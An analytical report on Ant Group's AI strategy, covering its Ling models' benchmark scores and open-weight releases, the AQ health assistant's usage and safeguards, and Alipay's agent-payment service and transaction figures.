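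By late 2026 Ant was well behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis tests models and combines the results in an index, on which Ling-3.1-flash scored 41 (凤凰网科技, *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash*, 2026). Later in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (송, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, 2026). Size explains part of the gap, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, five times as many as Ling-3.1-flash.

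Artificial Analysis (2026) then made the index harder and based most of it on private tests, so scores before and after 27 October are not comparable. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The gap between the best closed and open models was 12 points, compared with 3 on the old version. Ant is therefore trying to catch up with open models that are further behind the best closed models than the older tests suggested.

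Ant published test results for Ling-3.2-air, its newest general model. IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) lists a score of 58.28 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software projects, up from 26.40 for Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the previous model for text and images. Ant had already reported 56.6% on that test in July for the text-only Ling-3.0-flash, so if the test conditions were similar, most of the gain recovered ability that Ant's text model already had. The improvement on AutomationBench-AA, a test of multi-step office workflows, looks more substantial, with completed tasks up from 15.7% to 61%.

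杨 (2026) reports in *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布* that Ling-3.2-flash, the larger model, did better than Claude Opus 5 on three visual tests in Ant's own evaluation. It scored 85.86 against 80.20 on one that involves building websites from images. Ant may be close to the leading models on some narrow visual tasks, though Anthropic had already replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5.

### Whether a published model is a public good

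Published weights are close to a public good in the economist's sense. One person's use of Ling-1T doesn't reduce anyone else's, and almost nobody is excluded, because Ant released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it if they keep the copyright notice. Ling-3.2-air carries the same licence, according to TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026). When Ant announced its February 2026 models, it promised "open licenses" without naming them. Ant can't realistically take back weights once people have copied them, even from people who want to misuse them.

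Running the model requires many chips. Ling-1T has 1 trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active per token. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Storing them takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). A real installation would need more, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

The mixture-of-experts design cuts the computing per token to about a twentieth of what a dense model of the same size would need, because a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. But all the experts normally have to stay in fast memory, because the routing step may choose any of them for the next token. At the 27.5 yuan an hour that the Ling Team assumed for its premium chip, 13 chips cost about 8,600 yuan a day. Unlike the weights, which are a public good, the hardware is a private good,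 because users have to pay for it and a chip that is busy with one person's question has less capacity for another's.

Ant has tried to narrow this gap. For Ling-3.1-flash, it stored most of the expert parameters in a more compressed number format, which reduced the weights from about 534 to 292 gigabytes and the number of Nvidia chips in its test installation from eight to four, but the model still needs a server. Ling-3.0-tiny, with 7.9 billion parameters, runs on a MacBook and needs a little over 8 gigabytes of memory for a text of moderate length, according to 智东西's *刚刚，蚂蚁站在Kimi肩膀上开源了一款新模型* (2026). It scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 41 for Ling-3.1-flash two months later. So the Ant model that most people could run themselves is also among its least capable, and anyone who wants the better ones has to rent chips or use a paid service.

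To build such models themselves, others would also need more from Ant than the weights. Ant has shared a fair amount of code. Interconnects lists AReaL, a set of reinforcement learning software, and AWorld, a framework for training agents, among Ant's open projects. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Ling-1T's generation of models, links to a code repository as well as the weights.

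On 20 August 2026 Ant opened two base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It also released weights from earlier stages of their training, six sets in all, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). Researchers can use them to study how abilities develop, or continue the training with their own data. But Ant has not offered the pretraining data in any of its large-model announcements. For Ling-1T, that data came to more than 20 trillion tokens. Without it, nobody outside Ant can reproduce the models from scratch or fully check what they learned from.

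He Zhengyu's sentence was about AGI, but the models in these releases all fall short of it. Ant is irrevocably committed only to the weights it has already published. It has not promised in these announcements to publish a much stronger model, and such a model would be worth far more to Ant if it kept the weights private.

### Why Ant publishes its weights

Richard Bian gave Interconnects a practical reason for openness. He said he did not think it was really a choice for Ant, and that the leading laboratories were not the most open ones. He compared the situation to a card game in which the leader can follow its own strategy, but a player who joins late does best to follow suit, make few mistakes and stay open to what others are doing.

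Ling-3.0-tiny shows what a late entrant can gain from open research. Its attention layers combine designs from Moonshot and DeepSeek in a three-to-one ratio, and Ant could use both because the two companies had published them. But Ant could have done this while keeping its own models private, so Bian's reasoning is a better explanation of why Ant learns from open research than of why it releases its own models openly.

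Nathan Lambert, who runs Interconnects, argued that Chinese laboratories know Western companies probably won't pay for their services, so open models are their only way to gain wide use and influence. A developer who builds a product on Ling may later pay Ant to host it, or at least take Ant seriously as an AI company. Lambert also found it surprisingly rare for a laboratory to describe AI as something all humanity shares, as InclusionAI does.

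Open software was part of Ant's business strategy well before it talked about AGI. Ant Open Source's *Meet Ant Group* (2025) says that in 2019 the company took on the core team of Kata Containers, an open project for running programs in isolation from each other, and that Ant's own financial systems depend on the software. Ant therefore had experience releasing software that it uses itself and outsiders improve.

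The timing of recent releases fits the commercial explanation, though not perfectly. Ant launched Ling-3.0-flash on 24 July 2026 with free access through its own service and a model marketplace, and published the weights on 7 August, four days after the free period ended. Ling-3.1-flash followed the same pattern. Dobler (2026) pointed out in *Ling-3.1-flash* that the weights would come only after Ant began to charge. Ant published them on 15 October, about a day after the two-week trial was due to end. A few days of exclusive sales can't have earned much. The delay was more useful for getting developers to try Ant's service before they could run the model elsewhere.

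The base models and training stages are harder to explain by sales alone, since they mostly help researchers and competing developers. Releasing them builds Ant's reputation among the people it wants to hire, and is also what one would expect from a laboratory that believes in open research. In both Bian's and Lambert's explanations, openness helps Ant because it is behind. If so, Ant will have less reason to publish as its models improve.

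Ling-3.2-flash may be an early test. Ant launched it on 5 November 2026 through a chat page and a programming interface, with two weeks of free use. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) mentions no plan to release the weights. On 24 November Ant published the weights of Ling-3.2-air, which has less than a quarter as many parameters.

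## How the strategy shaped Ant's products

In July 2025, Ant said its vision for AI First was to make AI as convenient in everyday life as scanning a QR code to pay with Alipay in a shop. 环球网 reported from that month's AI conference in Shanghai that Ant planned assistants anyone could use for health, money and daily life. Through these assistants, ordinary people would also benefit from Ant's research on AGI and robotics.

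### From research to products

Ant said in 2025 that its health, finance and daily-life services already used the Ling models, but gave few details. It gave better evidence in November 2026, when it presented a family of health models called LingSante. According to 雷峰网's *从“望闻问切”到开源模型，蚂蚁阿福加速打通AI健康服务闭环* (2026), the two main models have 560 billion and 124 billion parameters, and the smaller one uses 5.5 billion per token. These are the same sizes as Ling-3.1-flash and Ling-3.2-air, so Ant probably trained its general models further on medicine.

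The health app also improves the models. Gu Jinjie, chief technology officer of Ant's health group, said that more than half of the disagreements between doctors and the AI involved missing information. Ant used these cases to train the model to ask more questions before answering.

These products do not depend on AGI. AQ, the health assistant, began as a trial inside Alipay in September 2024, five months before Ant started InclusionAI. He Zhengyu told 雷峰网 that AQ needs a model closely fitted to the app, and that Ant should not use its largest model for everything. So the research that most clearly reaches users is the work on cheaper, more specialised models.

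### What AQ does and how many people use it

AQ answers health questions, explains medical reports and keeps a health record for each user. It can also connect people to an online doctor or book a hospital appointment. By mid-2025 it had links to more than 5,000 hospitals and nearly a million doctors, according to 环球网. Some doctors have AI versions of themselves in the app, trained on their expertise. Lagonsin reports that more than 6.9 million people used these in 2025.

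The November 2026 version added video calls that let users show AQ a rash, a medicine or a painful joint. Ant also launched a health band and a ring, made by partners, that track sleep and other signs. 快科技's *阿福用户已达1.5亿* (2026) reports Han Xinyi's argument that AI is more valuable for preventing illness than for curing it.

GMT8 Press' *Within five years, everyone will have a trustworthy AI health caretaker* (2025) reported that Han set a target in September 2025 for everyone to have a trustworthy AI health assistant within five years, and for every doctor to have an AI assistant of their own. Han did not say how to measure whether the assistant is trustworthy. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿福冲上1.5亿用户，健康AI的“国民级”之路是怎么走出来的？* (2026), AQ had 150 million users after one year. That is roughly a tenth of China's population.

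Ant's user figures for AQ are easy to misread because they count different things:

| Reported for | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 100 million | Everyone AQ had served since September 2024, including inside Alipay | 环球网 |
| November 2025 | Over 10 million | People who used AQ in a month | 李 |
| December 2025 | Over 15 million | People who used AQ in a month | DoNews |
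| February 2026 | Over 100 million | Total users of the app | Lagonsin |
| September 2026 | 150 million | Total users | 凤凰网科技 |

AQ's user count passed 100 million twice, seven months apart. The second count presumably left out people who had only used AQ inside Alipay. Both totals include people who tried AQ once and never came back, so the monthly figures are a better measure of regular use. In late 2025, monthly users were roughly a tenth of everyone AQ had ever served.

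凤凰网科技 also reports nearly 20 million consultations in a single day. Even if each came from a different person, that would be only 13% of the 150 million users. Ant gave the same total of 150 million in late November, so either growth had slowed or the company had not updated the number.

Ant presents AQ as a way to reach people who have trouble getting good care. In September 2026 Han said that 55% of users lived in third-tier or smaller cities, that almost 30% were elderly, and that about a sixth of consultations took place between midnight and 6 a.m., according to 紫牛新闻. The night-time share is the strongest evidence that AQ reaches such people, because few doctors are available then. The share from smaller cities is weaker evidence, since most Chinese people live outside the largest cities.

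The figures for smaller cities are also hard to reconcile. The Standard (2026), citing Ant's sustainability report, said AQ served 84 million users in these cities, and put the app's total at just over 100 million in February. That would mean about 80% of users were in smaller cities, not 55%. The 84 million may include people who used AQ inside Alipay, or the figure may come from a later date.

### Whether AQ's advice is safe

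AQ's answers are for reference only and cannot replace a doctor's diagnosis. Ant's main safeguard is review by a human doctor. After AQ replies, a user can ask a doctor to confirm, correct or add to the answer, as senior vice president Zhou Zhifeng explained in 科学网's *蚂蚁集团周志峰* (2026). By November 2026 the service covered 16 medical departments.

The weakness is that users have to request the review. In a trial in June 2026, 15% of test users chose it, according to 证券时报's *蚂蚁阿福试水“AI+医生”模式* (2026). People have little reason to seek a second opinion on a confident but wrong answer, so the review can miss errors that users do not notice. Zhou also suggested that in low-risk cases doctors might one day supervise the AI as it works, able to step in at any time. Doctors would then check fewer answers individually.

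Ant says AQ tells users to see a doctor immediately more than 200,000 times a day. It gave this figure after a woman's account of AQ recognising the signs of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in her former husband spread online in October 2026. Doctors confirmed the clot and operated. 紫牛新闻 reports that over 50,000 of these daily warnings concern critical illness, including about 3,000 for pulmonary embolism, more than 10,000 for heart attacks and more than 16,000 for strokes.

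These numbers show how often AQ gives warnings, not how often it is right. Ant's response didn't include the two figures needed to judge the warnings: how many of the people AQ warned were actually ill, and how many seriously ill people it failed to warn. Too many false alarms would crowd emergency departments with healthy people, and a missed stroke could kill someone.

Chen Xiuyuan, a thoracic surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, was more sceptical about medical AI in general. He told 雷峰网 that a tool adds to doctors' work if they have to verify every suggestion. He wanted models to cite evidence that doctors can trace, and to give short answers at the right moment instead of thousands of words. Many hospitals also cannot run large models for thousands of people at once.

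Ant's smaller LingSante model, which can run on a laptop, partly addresses the last point. Ant has also worked with clinicians on a reliability test that measures how well models support their answers with evidence. Neither would show whether LingSante saves a hospital's doctors time.

Another risk is that AQ could favour Ant's own business, even without advertisements, because Ant sells insurance and connects patients to paid services. According to Wallstreetcn, Han said in September 2025 that health AI could earn money from healthcare, medicines and insurance, but that Ant should not focus on this for the next one to two years, a period that ends by September 2027. In December 2025 Ant stated that AQ's answers contained no advertising and no paid ranking, according to DoNews.

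### Money and daily life

Ma Xiaocai, Ant's personal finance assistant, tracks the markets, explains a user's holdings and assesses investment funds. In 2025 it was connected to more than 200 financial institutions, and users of Ant's wealth app could press on any part of a page to ask about it. According to 李, Ant also offers fund companies a professional version for their research. Like AQ, Ma Xiaocai gives ordinary people help that used to require an expert, and it raises a similar conflict of interest because Ant earns money from investment products.

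Ant has two overlapping assistants for daily life. One of them, Lingguang, answers questions and builds small applications. In October 2026 Ant was testing a version with long-term memory that can act without a new request. TechNode's *Ant Group tests personal-agent upgrade for its LingGuang AI assistant* (2026) lists test cases such as watching the markets, handling school check-ins and changing travel plans after a flight delay. Work on the upgrade had begun about six months earlier, before Lingguang's head moved to the health app. Ant had therefore not given up on a general assistant, even if it had moved some of the people working on it.

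The other assistant, Alipay's Ah Bao, comes closest to the 2025 vision. A user tells Ah Bao what to do, such as pay an electricity bill or order a taxi, instead of searching through menus. Ant launched it in an invitation-only test on 16 June 2026 and opened it to the public on 2 July with 72 selected skills, according to TMTPost.

Reporters who tried Ah Bao in June found that it opened the right services quickly but left the final payment to the user. For services not yet connected to AI, Ah Bao recognised the buttons on the screen and pressed them as a person would, and the user could not leave Alipay while it worked. It analysed spending but would not recommend particular funds. 21世纪经济报道's *实测支付宝AI功能* (2026) also cites industry sources saying that such assistants did not yet work well in everyday use.

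By August, Ah Bao was connected to more than 10,000 services, according to Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts ‘Explosive Growth’ in Agentic Commerce* (2026). More direct connections should mean fewer button presses on the screen, but the number does not show how many of them people use.

### How an agent pays

Ant launched Alipay AI Pay in 2025 so that agents could take part in purchases. People can use it in Alibaba's Qwen app, in the ordering service of the coffee chain Luckin and on smart glasses made by Rokid, among other places. Buying a milk tea might work like this:

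1. On first use, the user links an Alipay account to the agent by hand.
2. The user asks for a milk tea with little sugar, and the agent finds a shop and prepares the order.
3. The user authorises the payment with a face scan, a fingerprint or a password.
4. Alipay's risk system checks the transaction as it happens and can block it.
5. Alipay pays the shop, and promises compensation if something goes wrong.

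北京商报's *AI重构大消费｜AI支付，从“我来付”到“帮我付”* (2026) describes these safeguards, under which the agent does the shopping but a person still approves the payment. This is close to the first of Eric Jing's four stages of agentic commerce, in which AI recommends and the user decides.

In September 2026 Alipay announced plans for a wallet agent that would handle recurring purchases and help with buying and booking. TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) says Alipay's trust system will cover an agent's identity, intent, authorisation and behaviour. Ant wants to run checks on agents similar to the identity checks banks must run on their customers.

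Yang Tao, deputy director of China's National Institution for Finance and Development, told 北京商报 that current payment systems are not ready for purchases by AI agents. Their rules for standing permissions cover only the maximum amount and how often a company may take money. Yang thinks an agent also needs limits on what it may buy, from which merchants and during what period, and conditions under which the user can withdraw permission. With only a spending limit of 30 yuan, an agent told to buy tea could buy anything else for 30 yuan.

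The same newspaper warns that nobody has clearly settled who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing, because the user, the platform, the AI developer and the merchant could all be responsible. Ant's promise of compensation helps, but theft is easier to define than a purchase the user did not quite intend. Han Xinyi acknowledged the problem in August 2026, when he discussed identity, degrees of autonomy and liability as open questions for the industry, according to 财新's *支付宝董事长韩歆毅：当Agent替人买单，如何做到“可信支付”？* (2026).

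Tencent's WeChat Pay chose a more cautious design. Its users put money for AI purchases on a separate card with its own limits, so an agent that makes a mistake cannot spend from their main balance. This caps the loss, but it does not settle who is responsible for it either.

### What the transaction figures show

Ant Group (2026) announced that AI Pay processed more than 120 million transactions between 5 and 11 February 2026. According to Lagonsin, the total since launch had reached just over 300 million by May, so that week in February accounted for about 40% of the transactions.

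That leaves about 180 million transactions for all other weeks. If all of them came after 11 February, the average from then on would be 12 to 16 million a week, or 10% to 13% of the February peak, depending on whether the total runs to the start or the end of May. Any transactions before 5 February would lower that average.

Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions* links the peak to a Chinese New Year campaign in which the Qwen app gave away orders worth 3 billion yuan. AI Pay had passed 100 million users by 23 February, so the average user had made about three purchases by May. Many people evidently used the service to get a free drink and seldom used it again.

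After the campaign, regular use was around 2 million transactions a day. Alipay's Tap to Pay, in which a customer holds a phone against a reader, handles more than 100 million a day, so by that measure AI was still far from being as ordinary as a QR code.

### Han Xinyi's forecasts

In September 2025, Han suggested that apps might disappear and said he expected one or several "super entry points" to replace them, though their form was still uncertain. Since then Ant has mostly added apps. People can download Ah Bao separately, and AQ is also a separate app. Ah Bao could still become such an entry point, because it lets people use thousands of services through one conversation, but in 2026 it worked alongside Alipay's ordinary menus.

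Han's forecasts of August and September 2026 concerned shopping. He claimed that agentic commerce had reached its "ChatGPT moment", but his standard was low, since agents only had to be making real transactions. AI Pay's biggest week depended on free orders, unlike ChatGPT's early growth. Sina (新浪网) noted after Han's speech that the industry still had to turn people who came for subsidies or novelty into regular users.

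Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, told Yicai Global that merchants would quickly become less willing to take part if they saw no tangible benefits. Alipay has set up an annual prize of 10 million yuan for agents, a small sum next to Ant's research budget of 35 billion yuan. A fair test of Han's August forecast would be whether AI Pay exceeds 120 million transactions in an ordinary week without a giveaway by August 2027.

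Wu Minzhi, who runs the merged Alipay group, said at the launch of an in-car assistant in late November 2026 that AI's true worth lay in practical applications and not merely in the models. ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026) quotes her as saying that "every product is worth rebuilding".

### "Enterprise AGI"

Ant Digital Technologies, the unit that sells technology to other companies, has started using AGI as a label for its products. In July 2025 it was showing Agentar, a platform on which companies build and test agents. It had worked with partners to develop more than 100 financial applications for Agentar, in areas such as risk control, marketing and wealth management, according to 环球网. By March 2026 Ant Digital was presenting its models and industry applications as an "Enterprise AGI strategy".

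The label reverses the term's usual meaning, because companies buy software like Agentar to do particular tasks with their own data, not for general ability. Han argues that a company's AI should learn from that company's processes, which also implies specialised systems.

The AGI sales label also weakens He Zhengyu's statement about AGI as a public good. Either Ant Digital's products count as AGI and Ant is already selling it, or the label has nothing to do with the goal He Zhengyu is recruiting researchers to pursue.
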